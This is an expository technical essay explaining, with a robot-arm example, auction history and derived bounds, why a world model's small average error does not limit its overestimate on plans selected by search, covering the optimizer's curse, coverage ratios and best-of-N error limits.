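# Why a world model's accuracy on typical cases does not bound its error on optimized choices

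## The model, the search and the error at issue

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. Engineers write some world models by hand, from the equations of a machine or a chemical process, and train others on recorded data. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual form, in which the model takes the current state and one or more actions and returns the next state or several future states. The state may be a camera image, a list of positions, or a compressed code that a neural network computes from an image. The predictions must change with the action in a way that is useful for deciding what to do, so a program that only generates plausible video does not qualify.

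A world model makes planning possible. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) describes the approach as asking what will happen if one takes each action, and choosing by the answers. A planner proposes many actions, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner carries out the action with the best predicted outcome. Testing a bad action in the model uses only computing time. But the planner selects high predictions rather than a random sample, and a prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates it.

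### A robot arm that scores its plans

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a marked spot on a shelf. A plan is a sequence of arm movements, and "action" below means either a single movement or a whole plan. The arm's world model learned from recordings of human operators steering the arm by hand. For any plan, the model predicts where the cup will end up, and a scoring rule turns that prediction into the plan's *predicted value*, a number from 0 to 100, with 100 for a cup exactly on the spot. The plan's *true value* is how good it proves to be, on the same scale, when the arm carries it out. The *model error* for plan a is e(a) = v̂(a) − v(a), where v̂(a) is the predicted value and v(a) is the true value, so a positive error means that the model overrates the plan. Many real planners instead minimize a quantity such as the distance to a goal, so the sign flips and an overrated plan is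 one for which the predicted quantity is too low.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a working system of this kind. Its model learned from about 62 hours of video of a tabletop robot arm, and the system scores a plan by how close the predicted outcome is to a picture of the goal. In two laboratories absent from the training video, the arm reached its target position in every trial. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and grasped a box in 25%.

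The *typical distribution* consists of the plans and situations on which developers train and test a model, weighted by how often each occurs there. For the arm with the cup, this is whatever the operators happened to do. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* considers only single movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones lie too far outside the recordings. A *search* is any procedure that picks a plan because the model gives it a high score, and the plan it returns is the *chosen action*.

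### Average error and the error on the chosen plan

Here are ten plans for the cup, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Predicted value | True value | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight path, slow | 61 | 63 | −2 |
| 2. Straight path, fast | 55 | 53 | +2 |
| 3. High arc, slow | 70 | 73 | −3 |
| 4. High arc, fast | 48 | 49 | −1 |
| 5. Around the jar on the left | 66 | 64 | +2 |
| 6. Around the jar on the right | 74 | 76 | −2 |
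| 7. Slide along the table, then lift | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 8. Lift first, then reach over the jar | 79 | 82 | −3 |
| 9. Turn the wrist, then lift | 52 | 51 | +1 |
| 10. Fast swing through the gap by the jar | 91 | 54 | +37 |
| Average | 65.5 | 62.5 | +3.0 |

The model is off by 3 points or less on nine of the ten plans. Its errors average +3.0 over all ten, or 5.4 if one ignores their signs. A test on the recordings would give a smaller average because they rarely include plan 10, which swings the arm through the gap. If the operators used plan 10 once in a thousand recordings and the other nine plans equally often, the average size of the error would be 1.9 points. A tester could then correctly report that the model is accurate to within two points on average, even though it is off by 37 points on plan 10, which is the plan the search returns.

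The search returns plan 10 because of that error, though the plan ranks seventh by true value. The model's average error over typical plans is therefore separate from its error on the plan the search returns, and the accuracy figure that usually accompanies a model measures only the former. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) likewise explains that optimization concentrates on action sequences where the learned error happens to be favourable, and that such errors can be rare in the training data. Plain noise in the predictions is enough to produce some of the gap between the two errors, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

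Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, measured the gap on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot hand moves objects. Their planner minimized a cost, the distance between the predicted outcome and a goal image. The plan with the lowest predicted cost failed in 68 of 112 tasks, and in all 68 the real cost was higher than the predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3. Each task also had a known solution, whose real cost was zero. The model's predicted cost was 0.58 for these solutions and 0.32 for the plans the search selected. The error came from the model's predictions rather than the cost formula. Within a task, the formula ranked a successful plan ahead of a failed one in 98% of pairs when the researchers applied it to real outcomes, but in only 25% when they applied it to the model's predictions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

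### Overestimate and regret

A chosen action can turn out worse than the model predicted, and it can also be worse than another available action. The *overestimate* is the model error on the chosen action, averaged over runs of the search; decision analysts call it expected disappointment. *Regret* is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one. The table shows both problems. The model predicted 91 and the arm achieved 54, a shortfall of 37, while plan 8 would have achieved 82, so the regret is 28.

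Regret and a shortfall from the predicted value can each occur alone. Suppose we remove plan 10 from the list and the model rates each of the other nine exactly 10 points too high. The search returns plan 8, which the model rates at 92 but which is worth 82. No other plan is better, so the regret is zero, but the result is 10 points below the prediction. Now suppose the model makes the table's original predictions for the nine plans, except that it rates plan 8 at 70. The search returns plan 6, which the model rates at 74 and which is worth 76. The result is better than predicted, but the regret is 6 because the arm passed over plan 8, which is worth 82.

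Disappointment without regret can occur even when the model has no systematic bias. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an example with three equally good options whose estimates carry random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average, although no other choice would have been better.

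An identity in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates the error on the chosen plan to the regret. The paper is about experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the winner, but the same algebra applies here. The predicted value of the chosen plan exceeds the true value of the best plan by 91 − 82 = 9. Subtracting this from the error on the chosen plan gives the regret, 37 − 9 = 28. Regret depends only on which plan the search picks, so lowering all predictions by the same amount can reduce the error on the chosen plan but does not change the regret. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected estimates worked well for choosing an option. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate, gave a less biased forecast when the options were close together.

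Errors that all candidates share therefore do not matter for the choice, as Jia and colleagues note, but errors that differ between candidates do. An average error mixes the two. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated them by comparing 300 plans from the same starting point, across four models and four tasks. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, artificially correcting only the differing part led to better plans than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. However, a shared error can also affect the choice, because these models predict a state from which the planner computes a squared distance to the goal, and shifting every predicted state by the same amount can change the order of the distances. In a separate experiment with another model, correcting the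 shared part worked better on two tasks. One cannot tell from the size of the total error which part to correct.

Large regret can come from a scoring rule that ranks real outcomes badly, as well as from a bad forecast. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran the candidate plans in a simulator and measured regret on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random. In PointMaze, where a ball must reach a marked region of a maze, one model's regret was 0.61 when the rule scored predicted outcomes and 0.06 when it scored observed ones, so nearly all of the regret came from the forecast. In Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, the same change lowered regret only from 0.58 to 0.53, so a perfect forecast would hardly have helped. Both faults count as model error here because both affect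 the predicted value, which is the number a user sees.

### Three kinds of search

The simplest search method is best-of-N, which draws N candidate plans, has the model rate each, and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Janner calls it random shooting. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes its current use in robotics, where a trained policy proposes several short action sequences, the model predicts where each leads, and the robot executes the one with the best predicted outcome. Searching harder can mean increasing N or using more varied candidates, and variety mattered more in their tests. The policy's own proposals typically left the robot's hand in positions less than half a centimetre apart, so extra samples added almost no real choice. Shifting a proposal by 2 to 10 centimetres gave the search meaningfully different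 options.

In each round, the cross-entropy method, or CEM, draws a batch of plans from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them with the model, and keeps the best few, the elites. It then moves the distribution to the mean of the elites and adjusts its width to match their spread before the next round. Some versions return the best-rated plan from any round, while others return the mean of the last distribution, a plan that, as Zhang and Li point out, the model has never scored. Searching harder means more plans per round or more rounds; the settings in *LeWorldModel* (2026), 300 plans and 30 rounds, come to 9,000 predictions for one decision. Because each round shapes the next, an early mistake can persist. In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) replaced only the first round's elites with the plans that had done best in the simulator, then ran the search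 for three more rounds on the unchanged model. The plan it selected had a lower real cost in all 12 of their test units, six for each of two simulated bodies.

Gradient search needs a differentiable model, such as a neural network. It starts from a single plan, often a random one, calculates how the predicted value would respond to a small change in each movement, and adjusts all the movements slightly in the direction that raises it. It then repeats this from the new plan. Searching harder means taking more steps or trying more starting plans. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tracked the predicted and true distances to the goal during such a search in PointMaze. As the search went on, the predicted distance shrank without a matching fall in the true distance, so the gap between them widened. CEM showed practically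 no gap in the same test. The researchers suspect that small, smooth steps lead easily into states that the training data never covered. They may be right, but sampling is no general protection, since the Metaworld failures described above came from CEM.

Whether searching harder helps depends on why the plan fell short. Sometimes the model would have rated a good plan highest but the search never tried it, and more searching can fix that. Zhang and Li raised the success rate of a single plan in Push-T from 12.5% to 67.4% by going from 5 rounds of 64 plans to 30 rounds of 300, with the same model and scoring rule. In other cases the search tries a good plan, but the model rates a worse one higher. When Jia and colleagues made their CEM batches four times larger, one model's successes on a version of Push-T rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted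 cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the same model's successes went from 45 to 43. A second model's successes rose from 27 to 34, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### What a judge of such a system has to ask

Someone who must decide whether the arm may carry out its chosen plan needs answers to these questions:

1. If the predictions are noisy but otherwise fair, how far will the best-rated of N plans fall short of its rating?
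2. Given a small average error on typical plans, how large can the error on the chosen plan be?
3. Does searching harder keep improving the result, or does it at some point improve only the prediction?
4. Are there plans that the model predicts will succeed and that fail, and can the search in use reach them?
5. By how much should one mark down a predicted value before relying on it?
6. Has the model been trained on the sort of plan that the search tends to return, and how much does that help?
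7. What do good accuracy on fresh recordings, well-calibrated confidence and a careful split of the data tell one about the chosen plan?
8. How can one measure the error on chosen plans directly, and how many trials does that take?
9. When a safety check made on the model passes a plan, what follows for the real arm and the real cup?

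## How far the best-looking option is overrated

Even if a model's errors are pure noise, so that its prediction for any given plan is right on average, the plan a search returns will tend to fall short of its predicted value. The size of the shortfall depends on the size of the noise and the number of candidates. Oil companies encountered this effect at auctions before decision analysts described it for a single decision maker.

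### Why winning bidders overpay

In a sealed-bid auction for drilling rights, several companies bid for the same tract without seeing one another's bids. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most and win, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a textbook chapter, calculates how often this happens with five independent estimates, each as likely to be too high as too low. All five are too low in only one of 32 auctions on average, so the highest is too high 97% of the time.

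Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published this explanation in 1971, in the paper that introduced the term *winner's curse*. Capen later told the story in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. In the early 1960s the company won nearly everything it bid on at one Gulf of Mexico sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Before the next sale, the geologists lowered the odds of finding oil, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and Campbell took off about another 30%. No one allowed for the others' cuts, and the company bought nothing. The engineers then simulated the auctions and recommended bidding about 30% of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

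The evidence is less clear on whether the bidders as a group lost money. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews two analyses of the Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. One found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. The other used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found a profit. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 large bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

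A jar of coins makes a cleaner test because the experimenter knows what it is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran 48 auctions in which 419 business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students underestimated the value on average, at $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, a loss of $2.01. Students who knew they faced more rivals did not bid significantly less, although a win against 25 rivals is stronger evidence of an overestimate than a win against three. In another experiment that Thaler describes, small groups of bidders made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction.

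Thaler distinguishes two meanings of the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or may make a smaller profit than estimated. The second meaning carries over to planning, where the model overestimates the value of the chosen option.

### One decision maker with many estimates

The disappointment also occurs outside auctions. Harrison and March showed in 1984 that people who choose among many uncertain options will on average get less than they expected. In Thaler's illustration, a department that interviews more candidates for a post will hire a better one, but that person is also more likely to fall short of expectations. Smith and Winkler named the effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

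In an auction, all the bidders estimate the value of the same item, so each rival's bid is further evidence about that value. Someone who values an antique at $5,000 and sees nobody else bid above $1,000 has a reason to reconsider. More rivals also complicate the bidding, because a bidder has to offer more to win and the winner is more likely to have overestimated. A single decision, such as a robot arm's planner choosing a plan, involves no rivals. The planner makes all the estimates itself, each for a different plan, so one plan's score is not a second measurement of another plan.

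The proof that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment takes two steps. Let c be the chosen plan and b the plan with the highest true value. The search chose c, so v̂(c) is at least v̂(b). Plan b is the best, so v(b) is at least v(c). Therefore

v̂(c) − v(c) ≥ v̂(c) − v(b) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b).

For the ten cup plans, where the search chose plan 10 but plan 8 was best, the three terms are 37, 9 and −3. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero over the noise with the true values held fixed, so the error on the chosen plan averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives the same proof, adds that the average is exactly zero only if the search is certain to pick the best option. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

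It also limits the regret, which is the first of the three terms minus the second. With unbiased estimates the second term averages zero or more, so the average regret cannot exceed the overestimate.

A trained world model usually gives the same prediction each time it scores the same plan, so the "noise" here comes mostly from training. A different set of recordings would have produced a model with different errors. The average in the proof is over the models that training might have produced.

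### Why averaging does not cancel the errors

Even when every estimate is right on average, the estimates of the chosen options can be too high on average. In a July 2026 comment on Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a reader wrote that this had seemed to contradict the tower property, the rule that averaging within groups and then across groups gives the overall average. The reader's explanation was that the payoffs are themselves estimates from samples, so which option gets chosen is also random.

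*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler. Two plans have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. In three of the four combinations, at least one estimate is too high, so the search picks a plan it overestimates by 1. In the fourth, both estimates are too low, so it picks a plan it underestimates by 1. The error on the chosen plan therefore averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5.

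If a coin toss settles ties, the first plan's error averages +0.5 in the runs where the search chooses it and −0.5 in the runs where the search rejects it. The two cancel, as the tower property requires. But the arm carries out only chosen plans, so rejected plans that would have turned out better than predicted never improve its results.

Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, studied a case with many decisions. A school authority has two methods of teaching mathematics, tries both in every district, and wants to forecast the national average score if each district adopts whichever method did better there. Averaging over pupils and districts introduces no bias, but picking the better method does. The larger of two numbers x and y equals

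(x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

Noise in the test scores leaves the first part correct on average but inflates the second, because two equally good methods will nearly always show some difference in a small sample. Each district's forecast is therefore too high on average, and adding more districts makes the national figure converge on a value that is too high. The overestimates also add up when the owner of a robot arm that plans hundreds of movements a day forecasts the day's results by summing the predicted values of the chosen plans.

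### How the overestimate grows with the number of candidates

Suppose that N plans all have the same true value and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chosen plan's error is then the largest of the N errors. The probability that all N errors lie below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error does. Averaging the largest error over that distribution gives the middle column below. The right-hand column is a common approximation, where log is the natural logarithm.

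| Number of plans, N | Overestimate, in units of σ | √(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The overestimate grows slowly, rising only by half when the number of plans goes from 1,000 to a million. This is because the chance of a normal error above x standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2). The largest of N errors lies near the value that about one error in N exceeds, and setting exp(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 log N).

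This approximation is always somewhat too high, which makes it useful as a limit. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states that the largest of N normal errors averages at most σ√(2 log N), even if the errors are not independent. To see why, write M for the average of the largest error and take any positive number s. The exponential of s times the largest error cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of s times each error, and each term in that sum averages exp(s²σ²/2). Since the exponential of an average is no larger than the average of the exponentials, exp(sM) ≤ N exp(s²σ²/2), or

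M ≤ (log N)/s + sσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). This bound also holds when the plans differ in true value, because the error on the chosen plan cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates.

Ma and Tian (2025) give the standard correction, which makes the approximation more accurate by subtracting (log log N + log 4π)/(2√(2 log N)). The result is the centre of a limiting distribution whose mean is higher by about 0.58/√(2 log N). For 1,000 plans, that mean is 3.27, against an exact value of 3.24. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that is easier to use, (0.2069 log log N + 0.942)⁴, for N from 2 to 100 million. Its companion formula gives the standard deviation of the largest error as about 0.75σ for three plans and 0.35σ for 1,000. With many candidates,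 the shortfall is therefore close to its average nearly every time, so a single decision is unlikely to avoid it.

In the robot arm example, the errors in the table of cup plans are typically about 2 points, leaving out plan 10. If 1,000 equally good plans had independent normal errors of that size, the best-rated one would fall short of its rating by about 6.5 points. With 9,000 plans, the number of predictions in the *LeWorldModel* settings, it would fall short by about 7.7. Noise of this kind cannot explain plan 10, which the model overrated by 37 points, because the search would need about 10⁷⁴ plans for the limit 2√(2 log N) to reach 37. The error must have another source, such as a kind of movement that the recordings hardly covered, or come from a distribution in which extreme errors are much more common than in the normal one.

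Errors that the plans share reduce the overestimate. In the example with two plans, if both estimates are always too high together or too low together, the error on the chosen plan averages zero. If one is always too high when the other is too low, it averages +1 instead of +0.5. For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair of plans, the overestimate is the figure in the table times √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The nearly identical proposals in the robot tests by Gao and colleagues probably shared most of their error, so picking the best-looking one would have added little overestimate.

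### Plans that differ in true value

In practice, some plans are better than others, which reduces the overestimate. If one plan is much better than the rest, the search will pick it despite the noise, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler used a simulation to measure how quickly the overestimate falls as the options move further apart. Their three options had true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and the estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

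The figures in Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper were wrong because of a simulation error. They published a correction in 2007 after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the problem. Both sets of figures appear below.

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Corrected overestimate | Overestimate as printed in 2006 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
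| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 59% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 78% | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 83% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 1.6 | 87% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | 94% | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 2.4 | 95% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 2.6 | 97% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2.8 | 98% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The printed figures make the overestimate seem to disappear much sooner than it does. When the options lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54, not the printed 0.22. Ben-Haim's lecture notes of December 2019 reproduce the original page without the correction, and other accounts that rely on the 2006 paper may also repeat the wrong figures.

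The printed table is also inconsistent. Its probabilities of choosing the best option were correct, and at a separation of 1.0 they imply a wrong choice 27% of the time. A wrong choice is worse than the best option by at least 1, so the average regret is at least 0.27. The regret cannot exceed the overestimate, so the printed overestimate of 0.22 is impossible. The corrected value of 0.54 is consistent with this bound.

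The size of the overestimate depends on how far apart the plans' true values are relative to the noise in the predictions. If the noise in the arm's predicted values has a standard deviation of 2 points, plans that differ by 10 points are easy to tell apart, but plans that differ by half a point are not. A search that works well tends to finish among plans with similar values, because it has already discarded the clearly bad ones. These last candidates are close to the case of equal true values, although their errors are also likely to be similar, which reduces the overestimate.

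### When the noise spoils the choice as well as the forecast

Gelman stresses in his post that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. He is right when all the estimates are equally noisy and the decision maker knows nothing else about the options. The option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet, though the decision maker should expect its value to fall short of that estimate.

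Unequal noise can change which option one should pick. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label read 50 and was exact. The other nine boxes held 45 coins each, and the commenter made each of their labels by adding the roll of one 20-sided die to the true number and subtracting the roll of another. Those labels ranged from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 therefore held 15 fewer coins than estimated and 5 fewer than the box marked 50.

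The difference between two such dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2, and the largest of nine normal errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, or 12 coins. The highest of the nine noisy labels is therefore typically about 57, well above the exact 50, so the 60 was not unusual.

A world model's predictions are noisier for movements that are rarer in its training data. Suppose the robot arm's operators mostly moved it slowly. The search now compares ten slow plans, each worth 70 points, with ten fast plans, each worth 62. The model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the slow plans and 8 for the fast ones. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest predicted value averages about 73 among the slow plans and about 74 among the fast ones. The search picks a fast plan somewhat more than half the time and loses 8 points whenever it does.

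More searching makes this worse. With 100 plans of each kind, the highest predicted score averages about 75 for slow plans and 82 for fast ones, so the search nearly always picks a fast plan. With 1,000 of each, the averages are about 76 and 88. As the search grows, the predicted value of the chosen plan keeps rising while the arm's actual result falls from an average of about 65 points to 62, even though each estimate is unbiased. A Bayesian correction, which lowers noisier estimates by more, can rank the slow plans first again if one knows which predictions are noisy.

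## How large the error on a chosen action can be when the average error is small

The figures for noise depend on knowing how common errors of each size are. Developers usually report only the average error over typical actions. That average limits the error on the chosen action, but the limit becomes looser the more the search favours actions that are rare in the typical distribution.

### The coverage ratio

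The *coverage ratio* of an action is how many times more often the search picks it than the typical distribution produces it. In the cup example, the operators used plan 10, the fast swing past the jar, once in a thousand recordings. The search picks it every time, so its coverage ratio is 1,000. The model's error on plan 10 is 37 points, which adds only 37/1,000 = 0.037 points to the average error on the recordings. In the average error on the search's choices, that contribution is 1,000 times larger, or the full 37 points.

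The same arithmetic works for any search. Write p(a) for the probability that the typical distribution produces action a, q(a) for the probability that the search returns it, and w(a) = q(a)/p(a) for the coverage ratio. The overestimate is then

Σ q(a) e(a) = Σ p(a) w(a) e(a) ≤ C Σ p(a) |e(a)|,

where C is the largest coverage ratio of any action. The last sum is the average size of the error on typical actions, so the overestimate is at most the largest coverage ratio times the average error. For actions that vary continuously, probability densities replace the probabilities. If the search can return an action that the typical distribution never produces, C is infinite and the average error sets no limit at all.

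Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act, call C a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two versions, both defined in terms of policies, which are rules that pick an action in each state. The single-policy version compares the data only with what the best policy would do. The all-policy version requires a limit on the ratio for every policy, so the data must cover everything that any policy might do. A search that uses its model's predictions without correction needs something close to the all-policy version, because nobody knows beforehand which action the model will overrate. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that without some limit on the ratio, no method can learn efficiently from recorded data, even when the data are otherwise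 favorable.

### The ratio for best-of-N

Suppose best-of-N draws its candidates from the typical distribution. Let u be the share of typical actions that the model rates below a given action, so an action at the edge of the top 1% has u = 0.99. For a single random draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. The chosen action's u therefore has the derivative of u^N as its density, which is N u^(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the same density for programs that draw several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score.

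A single draw has density 1, so N u^(N−1) is also the coverage ratio. This ratio is at most N, so the overestimate of best-of-N is at most N times the average error. The ratio reaches N for the actions the model rates highest and is practically zero for most others. With N = 1,000, the search returns an action from the top 0.1% in 63% of runs.

This limit depends on where the candidates come from. If they come from another distribution, such as random movements, the limit uses N times the largest ratio of that distribution's density to the typical one's. The limit does not apply to CEM, which redraws its candidates around the best ones. When a round halves the width of CEM's bell curve in each of ten dimensions, the density at the centre rises by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Three such rounds raise it by a factor of about a billion, although the model has rated only 900 plans at 300 per round.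 Gradient search can also move in a few hundred steps to a plan that the typical distribution almost never produces.

### One overrated action in ten thousand

Suppose a model overrates one in 10,000 typical actions by 10 units and predicts the value of the rest exactly. Its average error on typical actions is 10/10,000 = 0.001. If all true values lie between 0 and 9, every overrated action gets a higher prediction than any accurately predicted one. Choosing the action with the highest prediction therefore gives an error of 10 units whenever the options include an overrated action.

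Best-of-N returns an overrated action whenever its candidates include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N, and multiplying it by 10 gives the expected overestimate. The last two columns show limits that can be calculated without knowing where the errors are. The first is based on the average error and the second on the root-mean-square error, explained below.

| N | Chance of returning an overrated action | True overestimate | Limit from average error | Limit from root-mean-square error |
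|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.3 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 100 | 22 |

With 1,000 candidates, the overestimate is already about 950 times the average error. A robot that runs this search 100 times a day will carry out nine or ten overrated actions in that time. Yet a tester who checks 1,000 typical actions has a 90% chance of finding no error.

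The limit from the average error is nearly exact up to N = 1,000. At N = 10,000 it equals the largest error in the example, so it gives no information. It is too high because 10,000 draws often contain two or more overrated actions, and the search returns only one. The true coverage ratio of the overrated actions is 0.632/0.0001, or about 6,300. For an action with typical probability p, the ratio can be at most (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) has the same expression inside a logarithm.

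*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates a similar case exactly. A program draws a batch of N outputs from five possible ones and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring of the five has a 0.5% chance of being drawn each time and a true value of 0.10. As N rises, the average true value of the chosen output climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68, because larger batches are more likely to include good outputs. It then falls towards 0.10, because nearly every batch includes the rare bad one.

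### What the root-mean-square error adds

Some developers report the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. In the example it is √(0.0001 × 10²) = 0.1, a hundred times the average error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, turns it into another limit:

overestimate ≤ √(average of w² over typical actions) × root-mean-square error.

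For best-of-N, the average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the limit is about √(N/2) times the root-mean-square error. For N = 10,000, this is 0.1 × 70.7 = 7.1. The average of w² is never larger than the maximum ratio C, as *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. In the example, the average error gives the tighter limit up to about N = 5,000, and the root-mean-square error does beyond that. Past about N = 20,000, both limits exceed the largest possible error.

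The true overestimate of 6.3 is 89% of the limit of 7.1, so the limit could not be much lower. For any N, an error that affects about one typical action in N causes nearly the largest overestimate that a given root-mean-square error allows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a corresponding result about regret when a language model draws N answers and an imperfect scoring model picks one. Their upper limit on regret has one term that shrinks with N, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows like √N times the root-mean-square error. They also construct cases in which regret grows that way.

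If we choose N to balance the two terms, the guaranteed bound on best-of-N's regret scales with the two-thirds power of the root-mean-square error. Cutting that error by a factor of eight therefore lowers the bound only by a factor of four.

Other ways of using the same model can do better than always returning the top-rated answer, but only up to a limit. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼√K times the root-mean-square error, where K measures how rare good answers are in the typical distribution. If the best action makes up 1% of typical actions, K is 100, so an error of 0.1 can force a regret of at least 0.25. Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this bound. It picks answers with a coverage ratio that rises in proportion to how far the predicted value exceeds a threshold. The user sets a ceiling on this ratio, and the ceiling does not rise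 with N. Like single-policy concentrability, the guarantee requires good coverage only of the good answers.

### Why a limit from KL divergence misses the rare error

Another family of limits uses the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the coverage ratio over the actions that the search returns. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N if no two candidates tie. That is only 8.2 at N = 10,000, since a logarithm grows slowly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) combines it with an assumption about extreme errors. If the error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ, the search can raise its average by at most

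σ √(2 × KL divergence).

Sub-Gaussian means that, for every number s, the average of exp(s × (error − average error)) is at most exp(s²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The limit of σ√(2 log N) on the largest of N normal errors depends on the same assumption. The KL divergence is at most log N, so the new limit is at least as tight.

The error in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1. Using that as σ gives a limit of about 0.4 at N = 10,000, while the true overestimate is 6.3. The inequality is correct, but the example doesn't satisfy its assumption with σ = 0.1. An error of 10 is a hundred standard deviations from the average. That would practically never happen with a normal distribution, but here it happens once in 10,000 draws. With s = 1, the average of the exponential is about 3.2, while the assumption allows 1.005. The smallest σ that satisfies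 the assumption is about 2.3, which gives a valid but weak limit of 9.4.

The right σ depends on how large the rarest errors are, so one cannot calculate it from an average error or a standard deviation. If a user knows only that the errors lie within a range of width M, the formula M√(KL/2) from Wahi's paper gives a limit, but in the example that limit is 20, twice the largest error. To get a limit that grows only with √(log N), one therefore has to know the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

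The KL divergence also doesn't depend on where the errors are. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the score overrates by 1. Raising the probability of an accurately scored output to 70% gives a divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the probability of the overrated output to 40% gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the average error to 0.40.

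### Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan

Most world models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. Developers often report the single-step error. The *simulation lemma* converts single-step errors into a limit on the error for a whole plan.

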